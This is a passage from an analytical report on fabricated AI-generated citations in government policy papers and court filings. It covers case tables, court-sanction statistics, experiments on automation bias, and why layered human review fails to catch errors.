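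News24 found false references in the immigration white paper within days of reporting the first case, after the Cabinet had approved both documents. Finding a second case so quickly suggests that there were more. Two documents are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and reporters don't choose documents at random. Even so, the Home Affairs review of everything since 2022 seems worth copying.

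Agencies can also hide cases by replacing a file on their website without a note, so that later readers see only the corrected version. Anyone investigating an office should compare the current reference list with those in archived copies. The removal of an entry may be an ordinary correction, but the office should be able to explain it.

### The cases side by side

Time to discovery runs from publication to the first known public report or complaint. "Not public" in the table means the institution has not described its reviews in any detail.

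| Document and known faults | Who drafted it | Reviews before release | Who found the faults | Time to discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy: at least 6 of 67 references fictitious | Communications department officials, with undisclosed use of ChatGPT | Department, minister's office, Cabinet | Article One and News24 | 2 weeks | Withdrawal after 16 days; two suspensions; new draft promised to the Cabinet by March 2027 |
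| South Africa's immigration white paper: hallucinations in 102 of 148 references | Home Affairs officials | Cabinet, though the list may have been a later addition | News24 | Unclear, but soon after Cabinet approval | Withdrawal of the reference list only; two suspensions; review of policy documents since November 2022 |
| Australian review of jobseeker penalties: invented references and a court quotation | Deloitte, using GPT-4o | Not public; the department accepted and published it | Christopher Rudge, a legal academic | 1 to 2 months | Corrected version; partial refund |
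| Newfoundland and Labrador health staffing plan: at least 4 false citations | Deloitte, using AI for some citations | Not public; the province accepted and released it | The Independent | About 6 months | Deloitte promised corrections and stood by its recommendations |
| EU cybersecurity agency report: 26 of 492 footnotes faulty | The agency, using AI for minor editing | Not public | University researchers in Germany | A few months | The agency acknowledged the errors |
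| US children's health report: 7 of more than 500 sources apparently nonexistent | A presidential commission; the extent of AI use is unknown | Not public | NOTUS | 1 week | Corrected version |
| US teen pregnancy grant notices: 2 of 7 articles apparently invented, 3 not in the journals named | US health department; AI use not established | Not public | Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs | Under 3 months | Court order blocking the new policy while the case continues |

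## Court filings with invented cases

An opposing lawyer discovered the US health department's false footnotes by looking them up. This happens often in court, which makes court filings the best public evidence on whether people check AI-written text. The lawyer who signs a filing is personally responsible for it. An opponent with every reason to find mistakes reads it, and the judge can look up each case it cites. If a citation is false, the judge often describes the failure in a public decision.

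Lawyers had a duty to check their filings before chatbots existed. In US federal courts, that duty comes from Rule 11, which makes the person who signs a filing responsible for its contents. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on AI, law firm managers should set clear policies, but the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill AI (2026). Government rules are similarly vague, but lawyers at least know who is responsible for checking.

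### How many cases there are

Charlotin's worldwide tally of court decisions, which had passed 1,200 in April, reached 2,334 in November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He counts decisions that discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference and in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls "a judgment call" in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He leaves out false citations that no court connected with AI.

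The tally includes warnings, so not every entry is a punishment. It also doesn't always identify where an error came from. On 12 October, 466 of the 587 US entries that involved lawyers listed the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified", by Vaquill AI's count. *State v. Smith* shows how hard it can be to trace a false citation to a chatbot.

The tally's growth is easiest to see by comparing its totals on different dates. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded the first two totals.

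| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Robert also reports a fall during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this fall is probably due to delays in finding cases. Charlotin added 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, but the quarterly figures for 2026 total only 1,390. If those figures are based on decision dates, the other 254 cases are mostly older ones that Charlotin found late, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

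As of October, people who represented themselves accounted for 59% of the US cases (885 of 1,492 entries), and lawyers accounted for 39%. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October.

These numbers are small compared with all litigation. Charlotin had found about 720 US federal cases by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Federal district courts receive roughly 300,000 new civil cases a year. Even if all 720 came from a single year, they would be about one in 400, and each case can involve dozens of filings. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." But the number of AI-assisted filings is unknown, so the share of them that contain a false citation could be much higher than one in 400.

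Counts also vary by source. In the same week of June, Charlotin had counted 1,058 US cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings about suspected AI citations on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively.

The British figures differ even more. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee lists 100 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), but he covers the whole United Kingdom and earlier years, and includes suspected and disputed cases. He provisionally attributes 64% of them to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

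### What officials said about why they hadn't checked

Some of the lawyers in these cases work for governments, so their explanations are the closest that court records come to evidence about officials. On 17 November 2026 the US Justice Department's ethics office released anonymised findings that two department lawyers had broken conduct rules by misusing AI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026). One had filed a brief with invented quotations and then misled the court about it. The other had uploaded documents to a public AI program in breach of a protective order, a confidentiality failure unrelated to checking AI output.

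Bloomberg Law noted that the second summary matches the case of Rudy Renfer, a federal lawyer in North Carolina who was defending the Defense Department in a lawsuit over health benefits. His opponent, Derence Fivehouse, was a retired Air Force colonel and lawyer who was representing himself. Fivehouse told the court in December 2025 that Renfer's brief contained made-up quotations and inaccurate descriptions of cases.

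Renfer first blamed the "inadvertent filing of an unfinalized draft document" and did not mention AI. At a hearing in March 2026, he said he had accidentally saved over his draft, panicked and used AI to "catch me back up to where I was". Law360's *Prosecutor Resigns, Judge Shows Slide Deck On AI Errors* (2026) reports that he told the judge he then failed to edit the result as he usually would. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026) reports that he filed it thinking he had reviewed it.

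The judge, Robert Numbers, didn't believe that panic was the reason. Renfer said he noticed the lost draft on 22 December, and he filed the new brief the next day, although it wasn't due until 30 December, according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* (2026). He had another week to look up the quotations. Renfer also said that he and the head of his division had decided together that the misleading correction was appropriate.

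A Georgia trial judge missed false citations in an order that a prosecutor had largely prepared. Deborah Leslie, the county prosecutor, used AI to help write briefs opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder. Leslie also drafted a proposed order for the judge, which is common practice. Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, wrote for the majority of the state's Supreme Court that nine citations in the order the judge issued did not exist or did not support the point. Leslie later identified another twelve bad citations in her briefs to the trial court.

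When a justice asked Leslie in March 2026 whether the false citations had been in her version of the order, she said she did "not believe so". She later acknowledged that they were hers. According to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026), she said in an affidavit that she had used AI alongside ordinary research tools to explain the law in more detail and had not independently verified the cases it supplied. Her explanation does not cover why she didn't look them up.

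The court suspended her from practising before it for six months and ordered the trial court to write a new order without help from either side's lawyers. Land did not describe how the trial judge had reviewed the draft, but urged trial courts to read such drafts carefully because a lawyer may have used AI to write them.

Two federal judges have issued faulty orders that their own staff drafted with AI. Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order in July 2025. He said that drafts in his office normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but this one went onto the public record before that happened. The other judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT. According to PYMNTS, the intern did so without approval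 or disclosure. That draft also went out before anyone had reviewed it. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that litigants found the errors in both cases.

Wingate's office now requires an independent review of every draft and a printout to verify each cited case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. This rule is much more specific than "review all drafts", and someone can check that it was followed by asking to see the printouts. An appeals court still vacated his injunction against a Mississippi law on diversity programmes on 22 October 2026 and gave the case to another judge, according to Robinson (2026) in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*.

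In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor also cited an invented case in the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. If so, she may not have meant to use a chatbot, and could have thought that a rule only for staff who use one didn't apply to her.

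These explanations come from people with careers to protect, so they aren't very reliable. Renfer and both judges said an unfinished draft had gone out by mistake. This can happen, and the file's version history could confirm it, but the claim is also convenient because it implies that a proper check was still to come.

### Corrections that nobody checked

People might skip a check because they don't expect to find an error. Once opposing counsel warns lawyers of a possible error, they no longer have that excuse, so their response is a good test of whether they check when they have a specific reason to.

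Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that campaigns against pornography, repeatedly failed to catch errors in their court filings. They represented a woman suing several Nevada brothels and worked with a local lawyer, Jason Guinasso, who used AI to write a motion asking the judge to reconsider an earlier ruling. One defendant responded with a detailed list of misused cases, false quotations and sources that did not exist. The woman's lawyers called this quibbling, and their reply contained more misquotations, which the defendant also pointed out. About a month later the lawyers filed a corrected motion, which still cited one case that did not exist and another for a point it doesn't address, according to extracts from the judge's order published by Masnick.

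Guinasso and six of the group's own lawyers were on the case, so there were enough people to look up two citations. Guinasso said he had been going through serious events in his life, and both he and one of the group's lawyers said the group was supposed to double-check his citations. But the group's lawyers hadn't read the defendant's list of errors when Guinasso asked them to review the reply. One of them then drafted the corrected motion herself.

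She argued that the motion still stood without the two cases, much as governments have said about their reports. The judge, Andrew Gordon, could test this. The motion had cited the two cases to support the claim that Nevada law makes a contract void if someone signs it under threat, and the woman's new local lawyer admitted at the same hearing that he could find no Nevada law that said this. Gordon denied the motion and ordered the group and Guinasso's firm to pay the defendant's legal fees for the episode.

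Other lawyers have fixed the visible error but kept the false claim. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law based on them, which the court called a coverup. In New York, a lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations filed many of them after learning of the problem, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate.

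These cases can't show how often corrections fail, because a lawyer who quickly withdraws a false citation and apologises gives the judge less to write about. They do show that some people don't open the source even after a warning. A manager who sends back a draft with one false reference should therefore ask for evidence that someone has checked the others.

### Whether penalties and certificates work

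In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported case of a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalled hoping at the time that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. There were 14 such US cases involving lawyers in 2024 and 207 in 2025.

This looks like a clear failure to deter, but more lawyers were also using AI. The number of known cases depends on four things:

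known cases = F × e × m × d

Lawyers draft F filings with AI, and a share e of those drafts contain a false citation. Lawyers miss the false citation in a share m of the drafts that contain one, and d is the share of these missed errors that someone notices and a judge writes about. Penalties are supposed to reduce m.

At the rate up to 12 October, there would be about 460 US cases involving lawyers in 2026, or 2.2 times as many as in 2025. This increase is consistent with lawyers checking either better or worse. If AI-assisted filings tripled over that time while e and d stayed the same, m must have fallen by about a quarter, which would mean lawyers were checking better. But if better models also halved e, m must have risen by about half, which would mean lawyers were checking worse.

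The fall during 2026 is also hard to interpret. Charlotin largely attributes it to better AI models and tools, which would reduce e, so lawyers may be checking no more than before.

Figures on AI use help only a little. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That share grew by a fifth, far less than the number of cases. But each user may now use AI for many more filings, and the survey covers law students, who don't sign briefs.

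People who represent themselves offer a rough comparison with lawyers, because they have no licence to lose. If the threat to lawyers' careers made them more careful, their share of new cases should fall, provided that AI use grew equally in both groups. Lawyers accounted for about 40% of the 1,058 US cases in June (roughly 420) and 587 of the 1,492 in October, which means they accounted for about 165 of the 434 cases added in between, or 38%. The share barely changed, though rounding in the June figure could move the 38% by several points, and four months is a short time.

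Penalties may also be too rare or too small to change behaviour. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, only 158 record a fine or fee award of more than $1, and 116 record a professional sanction such as a suspension. The median award is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204. In one bankruptcy case, the appeals judges told a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting colleague wanted sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. Some regulators have become stricter. California's state bar filed charges against two lawyers over AI-generated content in spring 2026 and agreed a licence suspension with a third, according to California Courts' *Two Attorneys Face Disciplinary Charges, Third Agrees to License Suspension* (2026).

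A heavier penalty won't deter someone who doesn't think they are taking a risk. A lawyer for the insurer State Farm, who used an AI tool that put nonexistent authorities into filings, said she had believed the tool was connected to her firm's legal database and checked citations itself, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. There are also always new users. A lawyer who filed invented quotations in a case about federal layoffs said it was the first time he had used AI to draft a brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*.

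Some courts have also tried requiring certificates. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in late May 2026 so that filings must include verification that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Another federal appeals court ordered a sanctioned firm to certify its filings for two years. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate from everyone but decided against it.

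None of these courts has published a comparison of false citations before and after introducing certificates, so it is unclear whether the certificates work. There is good reason to doubt that they do much, because lawyers already make the same promise when they sign a brief, as Renfer did. A certificate might still help a first-time user by listing exactly what to check.

Researchers could test whether Florida's certificate reduces false citations. Court filings are mostly public, so they could draw a random sample from before and after the rule changed, look up every citation, and do the same in a neighbouring state without the rule. The result wouldn't depend on whether an opponent or judge had noticed the errors. If false citations fell much further in Florida, and AI use had grown at a similar rate in both states, the certificate would be the most likely explanation.

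### What carries over to policy work

The court cases show that lawyers don't always look up their citations, even with a professional duty to check, an alert opponent and their careers at risk. An official drafting a briefing usually faces none of these pressures, so a department can't assume that its staff check just because they are professionals and the rules require it. But officials also have less reason to hide a mistake than a lawyer in the middle of a lawsuit, and colleagues may read a paper several times before a minister sees it.

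Additional readers catch false citations only if one of them opens the sources. The Georgia trial judge was in much the same position as a minister who receives a finished draft from a trusted official, and had the legal training to check it. The false citations still remained in the order for six months, until the justices raised them at a hearing. A minister is less likely to have legal training, and most briefings get no later review comparable to a higher court's.

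The lack of an opponent in a ministry matters most. Fivehouse, the brothel and the litigants before Wingate and Neals all read the text looking for mistakes, and had something to lose if they missed one. Even in court, this protection can fail if both sides rely on the same sort of tool. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides were using AI, according to *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026). A ministry's nearest equivalent to an opponent might be a rival department or the finance ministry, but they are more likely to argue about the cost than to check the references.

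It can also be unclear who should have checked. In July 2026 a federal judge rebuked a filing by Todd Blanche, the acting US attorney general, for citing a case that did not exist, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026). The head of a department with thousands of lawyers is unlikely to look up citations himself, so his name on a filing is little evidence of who checked it. The Georgia justices disagreed about a similar problem. The majority admonished the district attorney's office as well as Leslie, but two justices objected because a district attorney "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". The justices at least knew which lawyer had drafted the filing, whereas for many policy papers, readers outside the department that produced them can't find out who the drafter was.

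Policy claims are also harder to verify than legal citations. A US case has a standard reference that leads to one text. A checker still has to read the case name and find the passage, because Lexis and Westlaw have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same reference number, according to UNC Law Library. A policy paper may cite a dataset, an unpublished evaluation and a conversation with a charity, and there is no common place to look them up. Court records also contain little evidence on whether anyone notices a missing study.

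## Why reviewers skip checks or miss errors

Checking a source takes a reviewer's time immediately, while the benefit comes later, if at all, and mostly goes to other people. This explains much of the skipped checking without assuming that officials are lazy or dishonest. Other reviewers check the source and still accept a wrong statement, and a longer deadline won't necessarily help them.

### What a check is worth to the person doing it

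A reviewer gains by making a check when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the item contains an error, q is the chance that the check would catch it, L is the loss the reviewer could expect to bear if the error got through, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a junior official is deciding whether to check one reference in an AI-drafted evidence review. Finding the source and the passage takes ten minutes and would expose a fault, if there is one, nine times in ten. About 5% of the footnotes in the EU cybersecurity agency's report were faulty, and the official could use that as the error rate. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) also cites this case.

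The other numbers here are made up. If a false reference came to light and someone traced it to the official, putting it right would take two working days, or 900 minutes. Most errors never come to light, so suppose the chance of this is one in 20. The official's expected loss is then 900/20 = 45 minutes, and the check is worth

0.05 × 0.9 × 45 ≈ 2 minutes

The official would spend ten minutes to save two. But the same false reference could take up 100 working days of the department's time in corrections, parliamentary questions and a second consultation. At the same one-in-20 chance, the department's expected loss is 2,250 minutes, and the check is worth about 101 minutes to it. So even if they agree on the facts, the official can have reason to skip a check that the department would want done.

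The gap matters more as models improve.

| References with a fault | Value of a check to the official | Value to the department | References to open per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 minutes | 608 minutes | 4 |
| 5% | 2 minutes | 101 minutes | 22 |
| 1% | 0.4 minutes | 20 minutes | 111 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 minutes | 4 minutes | 556 |

With these numbers, the official gains from checking only if more than about 25% of references are faulty, while the department gains if more than about 0.5% are. Between those two rates, a department that leaves the decision to the official will get less checking than it needs. Below 0.5%, even the department would do better to check only the references a decision depends on, where an error would do more harm.

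Officials are also less likely to learn that they need to check when errors are rare. If 1% of references are faulty, an official who opens 50 has about a 61% chance of finding no faults, and could easily conclude that the drafts are free of errors.

Experiments suggest that people check less when checking takes effort or could cost them money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had 813 managers in private firms review documents with planted errors, then offered them a further review. In the comparison group, 98% wanted the further review when it was free, and 45% wanted it when an unnecessary request would cost them money. Some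 of that drop was sensible, because managers paid the penalty only if they had already caught most of the errors.

How carefully people check also depends on how likely an error seems. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, but a language model can write false sentences that read as smoothly as true ones.

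The rule leaves out habit and professional pride. In *The Decision to Verify*, some people consulted outside sources on every question and others on none, although they all had the same task. Some officials will check a reference because they think a briefing should be right, however much effort it takes.

### Experiments with wrong advice

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a reviewer might accept an invented citation or fail to notice that a study is missing. Most experiments measure only whether people follow incorrect advice, because it's easier to plant a wrong answer than to find out what someone would have thought of without the system.

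Experiments on public-sector decisions have found less blind trust in algorithms than the term "automation bias" suggests. In two of them, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

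*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested serving Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to expect crime. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. This should protect a department against advice its staff find absurd, but much less against an invented study that supports what the department already believes. A model is likely to supply that sort of study when an official asks for evidence in favour of a policy.

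*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

These results may not carry over to AI-written briefings. A prediction or a recommended patrol area is a single output that an officer can compare with experience, while a briefing contains dozens of claims and arguments for them. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed highly cited research on AI in government and found that 41% of the papers drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

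*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment with a chatbot's answers. The experiment gave 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules to 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who advise people on benefits but don't work for the government. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answers. Experts had checked the suggestions in advance, and between 53% and 100% were correct, depending on the group.

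The suggestions raised caseworkers' average score from 49% to 70%, but that average doesn't show how they did when a suggestion was wrong. The table covers the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
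| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On the easy questions, three-quarters of the control group answered correctly, but fewer than a third of those who saw a wrong suggestion did. Many of those who saw one presumably knew enough to catch the mistake but accepted it anyway. Wrong suggestions lowered scores at every level of difficulty, though the exact size of the drop on easy questions is uncertain because there were only four of them among the 35 questions.

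The caseworkers could also barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. These caseworkers would have had to guess the value of p to apply the check-or-skip rule.

Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other outside help, so the experiment tested how well people catch errors from knowledge alone. It doesn't show how the caseworkers would have done with the rulebook in front of them. Many officials also rely on what they already know when they read an AI draft without opening its sources.

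### Expertise, time pressure and warnings

Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias than volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the answer, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find the bias used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many earlier participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

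Officials fall between the two groups. They know more than crowd workers and care more about the result, but a policy official may move from fisheries to housing within a year and have to review evidence on an unfamiliar subject. Length of service may not help much either. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, who averaged four years in the job, experience was only weakly associated with better scores.

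Time pressure may make reviewers' errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they replaced a correct judgment with an incorrect one after seeing the AI's. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate was higher when it was wrong. Under time pressure, the overall rate stayed about the same, but the resulting errors were larger.

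The experts in this experiment had to make an estimate before they saw the AI's, but an official short of time can skip the check. A deadline could well do more harm in a ministry than it did in the experiment. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were especially likely to skip independent verification when they had a lot to attend to.

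Governments mostly rely on warnings and training. Gosciak and colleagues cite limited evidence from earlier work that warnings help, but note that they can also make people distrust correct answers. A general warning doesn't identify which of 80 references is bad, so an official who takes it seriously must either open them all or trust the whole draft a little less. None of the experiments above isolated the effect of training. The cadets did better than the public, but that may be partly because the academy selects its students.

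*‘Just like I thought’* found that explaining the system's recommendations did not change how much the Dutch officers trusted them. Research in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An exact page number is therefore likely to help a reviewer more than a paragraph justifying the model's claim.

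### When everyone assumes someone else has checked

A policy paper may pass from a drafter to a manager and then a minister, and sometimes a contractor writes the first version. Each of them has a plausible reason not to check the references. The drafter knows that a manager will review the paper. The manager assumes that the drafter has read the evidence, because before AI nobody could write an evidence review without reading it. A department that has paid a consultancy may assume that the fee covered checking, while the consultancy treats the client's acceptance as the final review. To the minister, the earlier approvals look like evidence that someone has already checked the references.

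The check-or-skip rule shows how quickly this weakens the incentive. Suppose the manager faces the same costs as the junior official, but believes the drafter has already removed nine errors in ten. The manager then puts p at 0.5% instead of 5%. If four people would share the blame, the manager's expected loss also falls from 45 minutes to about 11. Opening the reference is now worth

0.005 × 0.9 × 11.25 ≈ 0.05 minutes

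or three seconds. The drafter can make a similar calculation about the manager, and if both do, nobody opens the source.

Adding reviewers can therefore let more errors through. Suppose a reviewer who knows nobody else will check catches half of all false references. Four reviewers who each caught half, independently of each other, would together miss only 6% (0.5⁴). But if each relied on the others and caught just 10%, they would together miss 66% (0.9⁴), compared with 50% for the single reviewer.

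Wiles and colleagues tested how reviewers' sense of responsibility changes with who they think wrote a document. They gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes each to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents. The drafts and errors were the same for everyone, but some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. Afterwards the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents. Those in the AI tool group gave themselves 59 points on average, their team 21 and the AI system 14. Managers who thought the human employee was the author gave their team about 12 points more than that.

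Across all managers, the label made no significant difference to how well they caught errors, but it seemed to matter among those whose firms listed AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, managers reviewing ALEX-3's work scored about 16% lower on a combined measure of errors caught and false alarms avoided than those reviewing the AI tool's work. They also took 9 points less responsibility for the documents and were 22 percentage points more likely to request another review. A department with several layers of approval has reason to worry about reviewers who check less well and pass more on to the next person.

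In the initial survey, 23% of managers had AI agents on their firm's organization chart. If the same share held in the experiment, that group had only about 190 people, or about 60 for each label. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) gives the finding as 18% fewer errors identified in a study of more than 1,200 managers, and the article's published summary doesn't mention that the full sample showed no effect. The result is a good reason to run the experiment on officials, but it doesn't yet give a reliable estimate of the effect on them.

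Adding compliance teams may not help either. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) argues that new legal, risk and compliance structures can spread responsibility further without giving anyone clear authority to decide. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the case of South Africa's draft AI policy, which the department, the minister's office and the Cabinet all approved although nobody had looked up its references.

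*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that a recorded human review may be little evidence of control if the reviewer lacked time, expertise, evidence or authority. An adviser who receives a finished PDF an hour before a meeting probably lacks the time, expertise and evidence to check it. A junior official who finds a false reference on the morning of publication may lack only the authority to stop publication.

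### Whether thorough review can still save time

In July 2026, Relins and Birks of the University of Leeds argued in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review is incoherent as a safeguard for many of the tasks governments want to give general-purpose AI. They wrote about policing, but their argument applies to any office where AI does the analysis.

Older, narrow systems do a fixed task, such as estimating how likely a person is to reoffend, and their developers have measured how accurately they do it. The official does a different job, adding context that the system doesn't have rather than checking its workings.

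A language model that summarises evidence or assesses a case does work that the official would otherwise do. According to Relins and Birks, a reviewer can identify an error in the model's analysis only by already knowing the correct analysis or by working it out independently. The AI's contribution is redundant if the reviewer already knows the correct analysis, and otherwise proper verification means repeating the work that the AI was supposed to save. An office that wants meaningful oversight therefore can't keep the full time saving. Relins and Birks recommend pausing the operational use of such models in policing until there are methods and evidence to show how the models behave there.

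AI can still save work for a knowledgeable reviewer, so the claim that such a reviewer makes it redundant is too strong. An economist may see at once that a briefing has confused a tax rate with tax revenue, and still be spared writing the other 20 pages. But knowing the answer protects reviewers less than Relins and Birks assume. Most caseworkers could answer the easy benefits questions correctly on their own, yet most still got them wrong after seeing a wrong suggestion.

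Whether verification means repeating the work depends on the kind of error. Confirming that a study exists takes a few minutes, however long it took to find, and tracing a figure to its dataset is usually faster than choosing the dataset. But a reviewer checking for missing evidence has to search as if the draft didn't exist.

Suppose an official needs 20 hours to write an evidence review with 40 references and 12 important figures unaided, but only two hours to produce a draft with AI.

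| Check, added to those above it | Hours | Hours still saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 |
| Look up each reference (3 minutes each) | 2 | 16 |
| Find the supporting passage in each (10 minutes each) | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Trace each figure to its data (15 minutes each) | 3 | 6.3 |
| Search afresh for missing evidence | 6 | 0.3 |
| Test each step of the argument | 2 | −1.7 |

The first three checks leave about a third of the original time saving. The fresh search uses up nearly all of the rest, and the last check makes the AI-assisted review take longer than the unaided one. Relins and Birks are therefore right about a full check of this paper, but not about a check of its references. The comparison is slightly biased against AI because a careful department would also have someone check the unaided review, though its author would already have searched for the evidence and read it.

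A trial with officials gives their argument some support. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a system for Colorado's labour department that drafts follow-up questions about unemployment claims, which staff can edit or delete. Using real past cases, they compared staff who had the system with staff who didn't. The staff who used it rated it highly, but it improved neither the quality nor the speed of their work. It may have made different officials' work more consistent. A stronger model might have done better, but the state's privacy rules limited the researchers to models that could run inside its own secure computing environment.

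*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment on extracting information from complex documents and analysing data. Performance with AI varied between tasks, even those of the same type. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered more questions correctly with the chatbot than without it, and took about as long per question (37 seconds with it, 38 without).

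In a trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher than those who didn't, but took more time. A government department might reasonably accept better work that takes just as long, or even longer for an important paper, but it couldn't then also claim to have saved time. The case for these tools in government rests largely on time savings that staff reported in trials, such as 26 minutes a day.

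### Which errors current models make

A check is more useful the more often models make the error it catches. The clearest improvement is in invented citations, which Haman and Školník found were less common when they repeated their test of ChatGPT. A tool that searches a catalogue and links to what it finds is much less likely to make up a title.

Nobody seems to have published how often the leading models of late 2026, when used for policy research, misdescribe a real study, use the wrong figure, omit important evidence or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. These rates are harder to establish than the rate of invented studies, partly because specialists can quickly settle whether a study exists but may disagree about whether an omitted one mattered. Relins and Birks point out that a text can mislead even when every fact in it is correct, because the model has left out evidence or given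 some of it too much weight.

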